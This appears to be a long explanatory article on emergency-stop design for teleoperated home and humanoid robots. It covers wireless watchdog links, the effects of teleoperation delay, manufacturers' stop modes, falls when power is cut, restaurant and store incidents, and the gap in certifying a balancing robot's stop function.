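Koch answered that Tau's technicians watch the robots to keep people from getting too close. If something goes wrong, a technician can put the robot into a "safety mode" where it lies down on the floor and essentially shuts down.

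Keeping people at a distance protects them well if the robot falls, because nobody has to react once the fall has begun. A robot 1.4 m tall can hit anything within about 1.4 m of its feet, or further if its arms are stretched out. The operator has to see people approaching in order to ask them, through the speaker, to stand back. They can do that in a living room, but a narrow hallway or small kitchen may not have enough room to pass at a safe distance.

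Safety mode is gentler than cutting the power to a standing robot, but it is not an emergency stop. To lie down in a controlled way, the robot needs working motors, working software and clear floor space. It also has to move before it shuts down, which could be the wrong response if a baby is crawling at its feet or its claw has closed on someone's finger. If the robot has already tripped, it will hit the floor before the technician can start safety mode.

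Safety mode could be more useful after a fall, when the robot is already on the floor. If a technician can keep it there until everyone has moved away, it won't thrash around next to them. Koch doesn't explain whether the robot tries to get up automatically. A customer who sees it lying on the floor should leave it alone, given Goldberg's warning about the grippers.

Koch mentions only the technician being able to start safety mode, so that mode also depends on the technician's equipment. Weinzierl said the robot stalled during the MIT Technology Review reporter's first cleaning because heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The robot apparently stopped working when it lost its operator, which is better than continuing with the last command. But the customer may then be standing next to a robot that nobody can tell to lie down. A lost connection can cause the same problem.

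The remote link could also let someone else take control of the robot. The week Tau launched, the Federal Communications Commission barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoids because of unpatched security vulnerabilities, PYMNTS reports. The ban doesn't affect robots already in the country, such as Tau's. Koch told CBS News that the networking and computers are Tau's own, which should reduce the risk, but the Unitree body presumably still runs some Unitree firmware.

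Tau has done too few cleanings to show how serious Goldberg's concerns are. The news reports mention no injuries. If there were none in 200 cleanings, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent per visit, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. At the 1,000 cleanings a week that Koch is planning, that would mean 15 injuries a week, though the real rate may be far lower. Koch said of the robot's abilities, "We are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are."

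### Gatsby's robot, with an operator only when needed

Gatsby, another San Francisco company, launched a cleaning service in May 2026 at a flat $150 per visit. PYMNTS describes it as autonomous, with no live human operator. But Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports Gatsby's clarification that a remote operator may handle the harder parts of a job. Most likely, the robot normally works on its own and an operator takes over only when it gets stuck, which would fit both accounts. Customers therefore can't be sure that nobody is looking through the cameras.

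An operator who is only on call can't prevent as many mistakes as one who is driving. Either the robot has to detect that it needs help or someone has to be monitoring it, and the operator then needs time to understand the scene. This works when the robot can't fold a shirt, but not when it is putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove and hasn't detected its mistake.

During its first paid cleaning, Gatsby's robot worked alone in the apartment for about three hours. If nobody else was there, only someone who could connect to it remotely could have stopped it. Customers book through an iPhone app, but Geekspin doesn't mention whether the app can also stop the robot, or whether anyone at home could stop it during other visits.

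An empty apartment protects people much as a fence around a factory robot does. But opening the gate in a factory fence normally stops the robot, which probably isn't true of an apartment's front door. A flatmate who comes home early could walk in on a working humanoid without knowing how to stop it, and a pet that stays behind has no protection.

The way to stop the robot may also change between visits. Gatsby doesn't build robots, and Gadget Review's *Gatsby’s Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call* reports that it plans to use whichever maker's robots are best. One model might have a stop button on its back and another might have none, so the customer would need new instructions each time. Gatsby promises to replace anything the robot damages, according to Geekspin, but the promise covers belongings, not injuries.

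The Gadgeteer mentions a third arrangement, in which the Chinese company X Square Robot reportedly sends robots into homes with human cleaners for about $7. A cleaner in the same room can see behind the robot and hear someone shout. If the company gives the cleaner a stop control, the cleaner can stop the robot without waiting for a camera picture.

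## Stopping a robot by radio: measurements from Athena and NimbRo

With a wireless stop button, a Tau customer could interrupt the robot from any room. But a wireless button can't work like a wired emergency stop, which normally breaks a circuit. Current flows through the wired button while the robot is allowed to move, and pressing the button cuts the current. A torn cable also cuts the current, so the most likely fault has the same effect as a press.

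A radio button that transmits only when pressed lacks this protection. The robot receives nothing from an unpressed button, but it also receives nothing if the battery is flat, somebody has left the button at the office, or a fridge blocks the signal. Because the robot can't distinguish these cases, the household discovers a dead link only when it needs the button.

### A signal that means "keep running"

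Engineers usually solve this by reversing the signal, so that the robot needs constant permission to move:

1. The handheld unit sends a short message many times a second. Each message gives the state of the button, either "keep running" or "stop".
2. A receiver on the robot restarts its watchdog timer whenever a valid "keep running" message arrives.
3. When somebody presses the button, the unit sends "stop" at once and goes on repeating it, in case interference destroys the first message.
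4. If the timer runs out before another valid message arrives, the receiver stops the robot.
5. The robot stays still until a person resets it, even if the signal comes back. Otherwise a robot at the edge of radio range would lurch forward every time the connection recovered.

The receiver also has to recognise bad messages. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a wireless safety link that Siemens researchers built to a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. The link combines a watchdog with sequence numbers, which reveal missing or repeated messages, and a checksum, which reveals garbled ones. A network can delay messages, and without sequence numbers a backlog of old "keep running" messages could keep restarting the watchdog after somebody had pressed the button.

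The watchdog should also work if the robot's main computer fails. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) warns that software alone is not enough and recommends a watchdog on the motor control board. On the robots it describes, this board shuts the motors down after one second without a signal, whatever the last command was.

A "keep running" signal shows that the radio works, but not that anyone is watching the robot, because the handheld unit keeps transmitting even when its owner is in another room. The operators in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* had to hold a button to make the robot move, which does require a person, but few customers would hold a button through an hour of vacuuming.

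### How long the watchdog should wait

A robot that loses its signal keeps moving until the watchdog's timeout expires. The extra distance is its speed multiplied by the timeout, so a 300-millisecond timeout at 0.6 m/s adds 0.18 m before the robot begins to brake. A shorter timeout reduces this distance but causes more unnecessary stops, because every radio link loses some messages.

Suppose that the handheld unit sends 20 messages a second, or 72,000 an hour, and that each has a probability p of getting lost. The watchdog trips when n messages in a row fail to arrive, and the expected number of false stops per hour is

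72,000 × (1 − p) × pⁿ

The table uses p = 0.1, an illustrative value for a poor connection.

| Timeout (ms) | Messages lost in a row | Expected false stops | Extra travel at 0.6 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 11 a minute | 0.06 |
| 200 | 4 | 6 an hour | 0.12 |
| 300 | 6 | 1 in 15 hours | 0.18 |
| 500 | 10 | 1 in about 150,000 hours | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 20 | practically none | 0.60 |

Raising the watchdog timeout from 100 to 300 ms lets the robot travel another 12 cm before it stops, but makes an unusable robot tolerable. A full second adds a further 42 cm and, on these assumptions, brings little more benefit. Real interference, however, tends to come in bursts. If a link drops out for 400 ms several times a day, a 300 ms watchdog will trip every time, even if the link is nearly perfect otherwise. Anyone choosing a timeout for a home therefore needs recordings of the longest gaps there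 as well as the average loss.

False stops are also a safety problem. A family whose robot freezes twice an evening will look for a way around the stop button, perhaps by taping the handheld unit to the robot. Lowering the robot's speed helps because it leaves room for a longer timeout, which reduces false stops. At 0.25 m/s, a 500 ms timeout adds less than 13 cm to the stopping distance.

Ding and colleagues set their watchdog to at most 192 ms, which adds about 12 cm of travel at 0.6 m/s. Such a short timeout was practical partly because their robot stayed within a 3 by 1.5 m workspace with a single Wi-Fi access point. A robot that moves between access points in a large house would have longer gaps in its connection. They cut the connection in four ways, three times each, and the humanoid came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. The robot's halting movement took most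 of that time. They have not yet measured how often the link causes false stops.

### Athena's stop button

Athena is a 50 kg rescue robot with tracks and a long arm, built at the Technical University of Darmstadt. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot's remote stop, which cost about €83 in materials. The handheld unit has a button that stays down until somebody twists it, a second button that releases the stop, and a third for a "soft" stop that leaves the motors powered.

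The unit sends its state 20 times a second over two short-range radio links, Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-Now, and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower radio technology with a long range. If no message arrives on any link for 300 ms, the robot cuts power to its motors. One working link is enough to keep Athena running, which reduces false stops without lengthening the timeout. But if only LoRa remains, two lost messages in a row leave a gap of about 330 ms and stop the robot.

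The receiver must hold an electrical signal high for the motors to run, so a dead receiver or a loose connector also stops them. The signal passes through a microcontroller on the robot, but the wired buttons on Athena's arm can switch the motors off even if that microcontroller has failed.

Fabian and colleagues tested the remote stop in five scenarios and switched it 1,000 times in each. The last column shows how far a robot moving at 0.6 m/s would travel during the longest delay.

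| Scenario | Average delay (ms) | Longest delay (ms) | Travel during the longest delay (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ± 3 | 29 | 2 |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ± 5 | 113 | 7 |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ± 29 | 128 | 8 |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ± 4 | 62 | 4 |
| Clear view, 12 m, LoRa only | 249 ± 4 | 268 | 16 |

With a pillar in the way, the average delay is as short as with a clear view, but the longest delay is almost four times as long. A wardrobe or a person's body could have a similar effect, so this result is the most useful one for a home.

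Fabian and colleagues conclude that the worst radio delay doubles human reaction time, while the usual delay is too small to notice within the natural variation in people's reactions. This implies a reaction time of about a quarter of a second, which is realistic for someone whose thumb is already on the button. If someone takes a full second to notice the danger and press, the worst delay adds only about a quarter of a second. The radio is therefore the fastest part of the process, and carrying the unit in a pocket instead of leaving it on a shelf saves far more time than a better radio would.

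The measurements don't include everything that happens in an emergency. The researchers timed how long it took to switch the power back on, because the voltage takes a while to fade after a cut and would have blurred the result. The figures therefore cover the signal's journey but not the time the tracks take to stop. They also exclude the watchdog's wait. If all the links fail just as somebody presses the button, the last "keep running" message may still be on its way, and the longest time before the power goes off is roughly

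t_signal = t_delay + t_timeout = 268 + 300 = 568 ms

At 0.6 m/s the robot would travel 34 cm in that time. Such a long delay is very unlikely, but a designer who promises a stopping distance should base it on that delay rather than the 8 ms average.

The test supports the design more than it supports any reliability figure. Even if all 5,000 switchings worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The test therefore cannot establish failure rates like the one in millions of hours that makers publish for factory arms. Use in a home would also test the radio's range in ways the laboratory did not. The Darmstadt team reports a range of over 70 m in the open and about 20 m with obstructions, which is enough for most apartments but perhaps not for a house with a cellar and a garden.

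### Two levels of stop on NimbRo's robot

In November 2022 the NimbRo team from the University of Bonn won the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a $10 million contest for remotely operated robots. Teams had 45 minutes to train a judge, who then operated the robot from another room. NimbRo's judge finished all ten tasks in 5 minutes and 50 seconds. The tasks included using a power drill and feeling the texture of a stone.

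The NimbRo robot weighs about 140 kg and has two arms with five-fingered hands on a wheeled base. The operator sits in a station with two more robot arms strapped to their hands, which push back when the distant robot touches something. Both the operator and the people around the robot are in contact with powerful machinery, so each side needs its own stops. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes two levels of stop on each side.

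| Where | Software stop | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's station | The arms hold their position, and helpers can move them by pressing a button on the arm | The arms lose power and mechanical brakes lock every joint |
| Robot | The arms and head hold their position, while the wheels lose power so that people can push the robot | The battery disconnects, which shuts down the motors, the sensors and the computer |

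The team bought a device sold as a wireless emergency stop, but on this robot its radio signal triggers a software stop for the arms. To cut the power, somebody has to walk up to the robot and press a button on its body.

The weaker stop has advantages when a person is in trouble. The cameras stay on, and the operator's view turns red, so the operator knows that somebody has pressed the button. Helpers can push the base off somebody's foot and move an arm by hand. Cutting the battery power takes away the operator's view, but it works even if the computer is malfunctioning. Like Stretch after a run-stop, NimbRo's robot could roll away on a ramp.

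Some of NimbRo's safeguards are designed to get the robot moving again. An arm stops itself after a hard collision, and a supervising program then restarts it automatically and gradually returns it to the operator's current pose, unless somebody has triggered the manual stop. The main computer also has a watchdog, which reboots it when it hangs, and the software resumes operation in less than a minute. This was sensible in a contest where nobody could intervene without ending the run, but a home robot that starts moving a minute after it froze could surprise the person who has come to look at it. The maker should therefore require a human reset after a reboot.

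### Why NimbRo capped its operators

The robot's 2021 version could drive at 2.5 m/s, but Schwarz, Lenz and colleagues usually capped the operator's command at 1.5 m/s "for safety reasons" (*NimbRo Avatar*, 2021). They don't explain further, but stopping distance is a likely reason. With the same reaction time, signal delay and braking as in the earlier table, a robot needs about 5.9 m to stop from 2.5 m/s and 2.8 m from 1.5 m/s. It also has 64 per cent less kinetic energy at the lower speed.

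Even 1.5 m/s is fast for a living room, and the team could change that setting. On the second day of the 2022 finals, NimbRo greatly increased the robot's maximum speed and told the judge to take more risks. The longest drive, about 40 m, took 32 seconds instead of 60, which raised the average speed from 0.67 to 1.25 m/s. The team had a contest to win and a crew watching, but a cleaning company that pays operators by the hour would also be tempted to raise the limit.

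### A button in the home and an operator on the internet

Athena's handheld unit and NimbRo's wireless button are both dedicated stop devices. The person pressing one is near the robot, and the signal goes directly to a receiver on it. A remote operator using an on-screen stop button must first receive the camera image of the danger over the household's Wi-Fi and the internet, and the stop command then has to travel back the same way.

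When the internet connection drops, the remote operator loses the picture and the stop button together, and a frozen picture looks much like a robot standing still. A local radio stop should keep working because it doesn't use the router.

For these reasons the local stop should not share a link with the steering commands. According to *Light Communication for Controlling Industrial Robots* (2022), factory control units already use a separate line for the emergency stop. *ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle whose drive modules and main computer each run a watchdog on the other's messages. The vehicle also has an independent system with a certified wireless emergency stop that removes the motors' torque.

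Companies that don't want to design such a link can buy one. FORT Robotics' product page for the *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro* advertises a wearable button that sends a machine commands to stop, pause or crawl. The company claims certification to SIL 3, a level that allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. A parent could use the "crawl" command to let the robot finish the dishes slowly while a toddler is awake. The certificate covers only the command, which the robot's own electronics still have to carry out.

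The operator's link also needs a watchdog, and the right response to a lost link depends on whether the commands set positions or speeds. On NimbRo's 2021 robot, the arms hold their current pose when communication fails. An arm that follows position commands stops anyway once it reaches the last commanded position, but a base that follows speed commands keeps driving at the last commanded speed unless something stops it, so a missing watchdog is much more dangerous on the base. *TEAR* (2026) tested remote manipulation in simulation and found that delay mainly made tasks slower, while severe message loss reduced the success rate and could leave the robot acting on outdated commands.

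### How delay affects the operator

A slow but working connection won't trip a watchdog, so the operator ends up driving with outdated video. The delay can be short over local Wi-Fi. *Teleopit* (2026) measured about 0.05 to 0.15 seconds between a person's movement and the response of a remotely operated humanoid system. An internet connection adds further delay, which can vary from one second to the next.

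*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a home robot. Ten people steered a simulated mobile robot along a route with a joystick while the researchers delayed their commands by 0 to 500 ms. Driving speed and accuracy first became significantly worse between 200 and 300 ms. Brain recordings showed signs of higher mental workload at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, so an operator may be straining to compensate while the robot still appears to drive well.

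In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System* (Lim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), twenty people drove a simulated car between safety cones with delays of up to 900 ms, and collisions rose after 300 ms. One driver whose runs the researchers plotted hit one cone at 300 ms, eight at 400 ms and ten at 500 ms. Drivers at first became more careful as the delay grew, and the average time for the course rose from 5.4 seconds without delay to 6.6 at 300 ms. It then fell to 3.4 seconds at 900 ms. The researchers think that people gave up on controlling the car and simply headed for the finish. A company therefore can't count on operators to slow down when the connection is bad.

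A software driver reached its limit at a shorter delay than a person did. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026), a program steered a simulated car at 30 km/h using only the delayed camera picture. With no added delay, it completed all 30 runs, averaging 0.20 collisions per run. Adding 150 ms to the video cut completion to 50 per cent and raised collisions to 0.67 per run. With 225 ms added to the video and 100 ms to the commands, it completed 10 per cent of runs and averaged 0.97 collisions per run. The program corrected its steering for a position the car had already left, then overcorrected, and the swings grew.

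These thresholds don't transfer directly to a kitchen. In 150 ms, a car at 30 km/h travels 1.25 m, while a home robot at 0.6 m/s travels 9 cm. But 9 cm is enough for a hand reaching past a wine glass to knock it over, and arms can move faster than the base. The effect of delay also depends on the task. *ExtremControl* (2026) reports that added delay on a remotely operated humanoid cut successful ping-pong returns from 80 to 20 per cent, while stacking cubes only slowed from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. Most housework is more like stacking cubes, but the operator has to react quickly if something slips or a child runs in.

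A robot could measure the delay and lower its own speed limit to match. If the maker decides that the robot may travel no more than s metres on an old picture, the limit is

v ≤ s / t_delay

If the robot may travel s = 0.05 m during the delay, it could drive at 0.33 m/s with a 150 ms delay, 0.17 m/s at 300 ms and 0.10 m/s at 500 ms. This limit would slow the robot at the point where Lim's drivers sped up.

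### Making sure who sent the command

Radio signals pass through walls, and an internet connection can reach the robot from anywhere, so the robot has to check who sent each command. A checksum shows only that a message arrived undamaged, not who sent it. Suppose two neighbours own the same model. One neighbour's handheld unit runs out of battery, but the other's keeps sending "keep running" through the wall. If the first neighbour's robot accepts that message, its watchdog never trips, even though its own stop button no longer works.

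Authentication prevents this. When the owner pairs the handheld unit with the robot, the two devices store a secret key that no other device has. The unit uses the key to compute a short code for each message, and the robot repeats the computation and rejects any message whose code doesn't match. The code also covers a counter or time stamp, so the robot won't accept an old message as a new one. Rejected messages don't restart the watchdog, so a robot that receives no valid messages will stop.

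Authentication matters even more for a remote operator, whose messages steer the robot rather than only permit it to move. The company has to verify both the operator and the device, and check that the operator is allowed to drive that robot at that time. A correct password should not let an employee move the robot after their session has ended.

If a wheeled robot wrongly accepts a stop command, the household usually loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly accepts a reset or movement command, it may hurt someone. A maker can therefore check stop commands less strictly, allowing many people to stop the robot and only a few to restart it. The robot still needs a stop button on its body that works for anyone, because a guest has no paired device or account.

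## Legged robots that fall when the power is cut

Letting anyone stop the robot is a good rule as long as stopping is harmless. Stretch stays standing on its three wheels when it loses power. A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

### Why a standing robot needs power

A wheeled robot's centre of mass lies within the area enclosed by its wheels, so it stays upright without a battery or computer. When the motors lose power, friction or a brake stops the robot. On the wheeled robot covered by *E‑Stop Basics*, a set of instructions from the Korean company Rainbow Robotics, the stop button and the remote stop both simply cut the power.

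A humanoid's ankles, knees and hips hold their positions only while motors push against gravity. Its feet can only push on the floor, whereas a factory arm can also pull against the bolts in its base. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why a humanoid's emergency stop can't just cut the power.

When the power is cut, a robot whose centre of mass is 0.7 m above its ankles takes about 1.2 seconds to topple to the floor if its joints are stiff and it starts 2° off vertical. If its knees fold instead, its centre of mass can drop half a metre in little more than 0.3 seconds. A person standing next to the robot might have time to step away, but only if its joints stay stiff.

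The fall also involves more energy than a collision at walking pace. The Atom, a 62 kg humanoid described in Dobot's quick-start guide (2025), has 70 joules of kinetic energy at its top walking speed of 1.5 m/s. If a power cut drops its centre of mass by half a metre, the fall releases about 304 joules.

A four-legged robot is lower and has a wider base than a two-legged one, so it is less likely to topple sideways. But its legs also fold without power, so it sinks to the floor.

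### Limp, stiff, crouching or standing

Engineers can program a legged robot to respond to a stop in several ways. The responses that keep the robot upright depend on more of its equipment working.

| Response | What the robot does | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Limp joints | Drops at once | Nothing, if the stop cuts the power |
| Damped joints | Sinks more slowly | The motors' braking, and on some robots the main computer |
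| Stiff joints | Holds its last pose, like a statue | Battery, motors and motor drivers |
| Controlled crouch | Lowers itself over several seconds | All of the above, and normally the balancing software and its sensors |
| Standing under power | Finishes its step, then balances on the spot | Battery, motors, sensors, computer and balancing software, for as long as it stands |

Damping makes each joint resist movement, a little like a door closer, so the robot collapses slowly. A motor can do this without a battery if a switch connects its windings to each other. However, AgiBot, a Chinese maker of humanoids, says that the main controller of its X2 is operating normally in damping mode. If that computer has crashed, damping may not be available.

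Stiff joints work only if the robot is nearly still. A walking robot has to put a foot far enough ahead of itself to stop its body from tipping over that foot. Engineers call this place the capture point, and in a simple model its distance ahead of the centre of mass is

x = v√(h/g)

where v is the walking speed in metres per second, h is the height of the centre of mass in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h = 0.7 m, a robot walking at 0.8 m/s has to place its foot 21 cm ahead, and one walking at 1.5 m/s has to place it 40 cm ahead. If the joints lock, the robot can't take that step. With toes that reach 10 cm in front of its centre of mass, it would tip over at any speed above about 0.37 m/s. AgiBot recommends up to 0.8 m/s for the X2 in daily use, so locking its joints in mid-walk would probably make it fall on its face.

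A crouching robot has less far to fall, but crouching is slow. The Atom takes up to five seconds to squat, and Dobot notes that it does so without balance control. The X2 can sit down, but it needs a bench 35 to 40 cm high with a backrest. Crouching is therefore more useful after the robot has stopped than as a way to stop it.

The best response to an emergency stop is to keep standing under power, as long as everything works. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that IEC 60204-1 normally requires an emergency stop to remove power, but makes an exception if keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and the machine monitors its own standstill. A humanoid seems to clearly fit that exception, but it can still fall a minute later if the battery runs out or the balancing software fails. AgiBot also advises against using the X2's balanced standing mode on carpet, which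 rules out a good part of many homes.

### What the manuals tell people to press

The makers of legged robots don't agree on what a stop should do. The table compares four humanoids (Fourier's GR1, UBTECH's Walker Tienkung, the X2 and the Atom) and one four-legged robot, Rainbow Robotics' RBQ. None of them is a household product like NEO. The details in the last three rows come from Fourier's *After Operation Completion*, UBTECH's *Precautions* and Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*.

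| Robot | Milder stop | Result | Stronger stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | Three gamepad buttons together | Damped joints, slow collapse | Three other gamepad buttons, or the app | Limp joints, collapse |
| Atom | Two buttons on the remote together | Damped joints, slow fall | Either of two wireless buttons | Joints lose power |
| GR1 | "Stand" key on the remote | Stands under power | Emergency stop button | Not described |
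| Walker Tienkung | "C" key on the remote | Stiff joints, loss of balance | Button on the robot's back | Power off |
| RBQ | Button on the robot's rear | Damped joints, may sink to the floor | "Emergency" in the app | All motors lose power |

Of these, only the GR1's milder stop is meant to leave the robot balancing. Its "Stand" key is an ordinary pause, and Fourier reserves the emergency stop for cases such as abnormal movement, an electrical fault or an expected fall.

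UBTECH tells users of its Walker Tienkung to press "C" on the remote if they lose control of the robot, and to hit the button on its back if the remote doesn't work in time. Pressing "C" locks the joints, and the company warns that someone then has to support a standing robot because it can no longer balance. If a lever on the remote is pushed to the right, "C" disables the joints instead. The robot can fall in either case, and someone in a panic could easily lock the joints when they meant to disable them, or the reverse.

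The controls on Rainbow Robotics' RBQ work the other way round. The button on the body triggers the milder stop, and the app cuts the power. Someone used to treating the red button as the last resort would have to relearn this on the RBQ.

Rainbow Robotics is unusually open about how far its RBQ may travel before it stops, telling users to assume up to about 1 m for safety-related stops on flat ground and more on slopes or uneven floors. That distance presumably starts when the robot receives the command. If the RBQ were walking at 1 m/s and a person took one second to react, it would travel about 2 m in total, enough to cross a hallway. Its legs don't lock when the power is cut, so it can still slide or roll on a slope or stairs. The company advises people to check the floor and the robot's posture before they approach.

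Restarting the RBQ takes similar care. Rainbow Robotics wants people and animals at least 2 m away before anybody releases the stop, although the person who twists the button has to stand beside the robot. The legs don't move again until the robot receives a separate "Stance" command, so that person can release the button and walk to a safe distance before giving the command.

The X2's manual is less clear about how hard the robot falls. AgiBot describes the emergency stop as identical to the limp mode, in which the joints offer no resistance, but also says the robot will "slowly collapse". A limp robot shouldn't collapse slowly unless friction in its gears holds it back. Until someone measures the fall, it is safer to assume that it is fast.

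The manuals rely mainly on external supports to prevent falls. Dobot tells users always to use a tether or protective frame when the Atom is in motion, and AgiBot recommends a protective frame for the X2's emergency stop. These supports are practical in a laboratory with a hoist, but a humanoid doing housework can't take a gantry around the home.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In early 2026, a humanoid that entertained diners at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, danced into a table and scattered chopsticks and sauce. A diner filmed the incident, making it the best-documented case of people trying to stop a humanoid in public.

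*Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot* (Ngo, 2026) includes an employee's account that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* quotes the company's explanation that the robot had moved closer to a table at a guest's request and didn't have enough space for its preprogrammed movements. Both accounts can be true, since the robot was apparently carrying out its programmed movements correctly but too close to a table.

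SFist (2026) describes three employees restraining the robot while one repeatedly tried to shut it off through an app. Ngo reports that they had to duck to avoid its arms. The Daily Beast mentions a remote control instead of an app, so it's unclear which they used. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute video in which the robot keeps marching on the spot while three people hold it. Staff eventually deactivated it and it froze mid-move, but KTVU doesn't report how long the struggle lasted. TechSpot reports no injuries.

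None of these reports establishes whether the robot had a dedicated stop button. The American Bazaar, citing TechCrunch, says the robot appears to be an AgiBot X2 and suggests that the staff may not have known how to use a kill switch. If it was an X2, the stopping procedures in its manual account for some of their difficulty. To stop the robot from the app, a person has to tap a button in the corner of the screen and then confirm. The confirmation prevents accidental falls, but it is difficult to complete while holding a dancing robot with one hand and a phone with the other. Stopping the robot with the gamepad requires no confirmation, but the person has to know which three buttons to press.

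The staff probably didn't use the X2's emergency stop to end the dance, because it makes the joints limp and a limp robot wouldn't have frozen in mid-dance. This may have been lucky, since the emergency stop could have dropped a 35 kg robot onto a table with a pot of boiling broth. The restaurant needed a single large button that ended the dance and left the robot standing.

Boran argues in *The robot didn't go rogue* that switching a robot off has to be "obvious, immediate, and practiced". Practice is the easiest of the three to add. Haidilao's staff could have rehearsed the stop in five minutes in an empty dining room, and a family could do the same at home.

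More clear space would also have helped. AgiBot tells users to keep at least 1 m around the X2 free of people and objects while it performs. Restaurant aisles and the space between a sofa and a coffee table rarely have that much room.

### Getting hold of a moving robot

Three adults struggled with a robot the weight of a ten-year-old child because a balancing robot resists being held. When somebody disturbs the X2's joints in its balanced standing mode, the robot pushes back strongly and returns to its posture. It also tries to keep its balance against moderate outside forces while walking. The software can't distinguish a waiter's grip from a gust of wind or a bump, so the harder the staff pull, the harder the robot corrects. AgiBot prohibits people from intervening by hand until the robot has stopped and lost power.

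A shove can also set off a larger movement. In early September 2026, a customer at an electronics store in Saratov, Russia, pushed a humanoid called Syoma, and it kicked back. *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed* (Guevara, 2026) describes the security-camera footage, and *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* (Tom's Guide) covers the same incident. Several employees had to restrain and deactivate the robot, according to *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (OECD, 2026), a database entry with a machine-written summary. The coverage doesn't establish how they switched it off, how long that took, or whether the kick was a programmed move or an attempt to regain balance.

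These cases make a button on the robot's back look like a poor last resort. UBTECH tells people to stay out of range of the Walker Tienkung's arms and legs, but anyone pressing the back button has to enter that range after the robot has already failed to respond to the remote. Approaching from behind doesn't guarantee safety with every humanoid. The X2's waist can turn up to 196° in one direction, so its chest and arms can face somebody standing behind its legs. The Atom's hands can move at 1.5 m/s and its arms are 60 cm long, so a hand could travel the length of the arm in 0.4 seconds.

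The robot can also fall on the person who cuts the power, because pressing a button on its back requires standing well within reach of its fall. If the person is also pulling the robot backwards, away from a child or a table, it will probably fall towards them. Henry Evans's objection to two-legged robots is similar, but his concern is that the robot could fall on the patient rather than the caregiver.

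The Atom's wireless buttons avoid this problem because someone can press one from across the room. They need the "keep running" signal described earlier, because otherwise people might have to approach the robot if a button's battery went flat. If nobody is trapped and the robot can't reach anything dangerous, moving people away and waiting is usually safer than grabbing the robot. The button on the body is still useful once the robot is lying still, or when it is standing quietly and someone wants to be sure it won't start again.

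### A certified stop that ends at the robot

In an August 2026 study, Ding and colleagues, the Siemens researchers whose radio link the previous section described, examined how much of a humanoid's stop function engineers can certify with existing methods. Safety standards assume that a machine is safe without power, a property engineers call "fail-passive". But a humanoid is safe only while it actively balances, and the researchers call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

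They built a small factory cell for a Unitree G1, which carried a cube about 2.5 cm wide between two points along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the cell. A light curtain, a set of parallel light beams between two posts, guarded the open side. The stop worked as follows:

1. A person broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop button.
2. A safety-rated controller outside the robot registered the signal and sent a stop command by radio.
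3. An ordinary computer on the robot received the command and passed it to the walking software.
4. The robot came to a standstill and kept balancing under power.
5. It stayed there until a person had removed the cause of the stop and acknowledged it on a control panel.

The light curtain was the main protection, and the button was an extra.

To find the part they couldn't certify, Ding and colleagues compared their cell with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine's emergency stop. That design has three parts, each with a known rate of dangerous failures.

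| Part of the stop | Ordinary machine, dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the danger | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Engineers can calculate a rate |
| Deciding to stop | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Engineers can calculate a rate |
| Stopping the machine | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹, using two power switches | No known rate |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, or one in about 136 million hours | No known rate |

The total failure rate is the sum of the parts' failure rates, so it can't be calculated if one of them is unknown, however good the light curtain is. The part with the unknown rate consists of the robot's computer, which isn't safety-rated, and Unitree's balancing software. ISO is preparing a standard for balancing robots, but for now nobody can give this part a performance level.

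The study also measured or looked up how long each step takes. The light curtain takes 11 milliseconds, the controller and its input 19 to 50, the radio message normally 30 to 39, and the robot's computer 5 to 20. The robot then takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop moving, which is almost 90 per cent of the longest total, about 1.1 seconds. The researchers call this total the worst case, but it apparently assumes a working radio link. If the link fails and the robot has to wait for its 192-millisecond watchdog, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds.

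That time determines how far from the robot the light curtain has to be. ISO's formula for the distance is

S = K × T + C

Here S is the smallest permitted distance in metres, K is the speed of an approaching person, T is the total stopping time in seconds, and C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach through the beams before they detect it. The standard sets K at 1.6 m/s for walking. With T = 1.3 seconds, a person covers about 2.1 m before the robot stops. A robot walking towards them at 0.6 m/s adds up to 0.8 m. The cell measures only 3 by 1.5 m. Ding and colleagues don't publish a final distance, because the stopping time depends on software that they can't certify.

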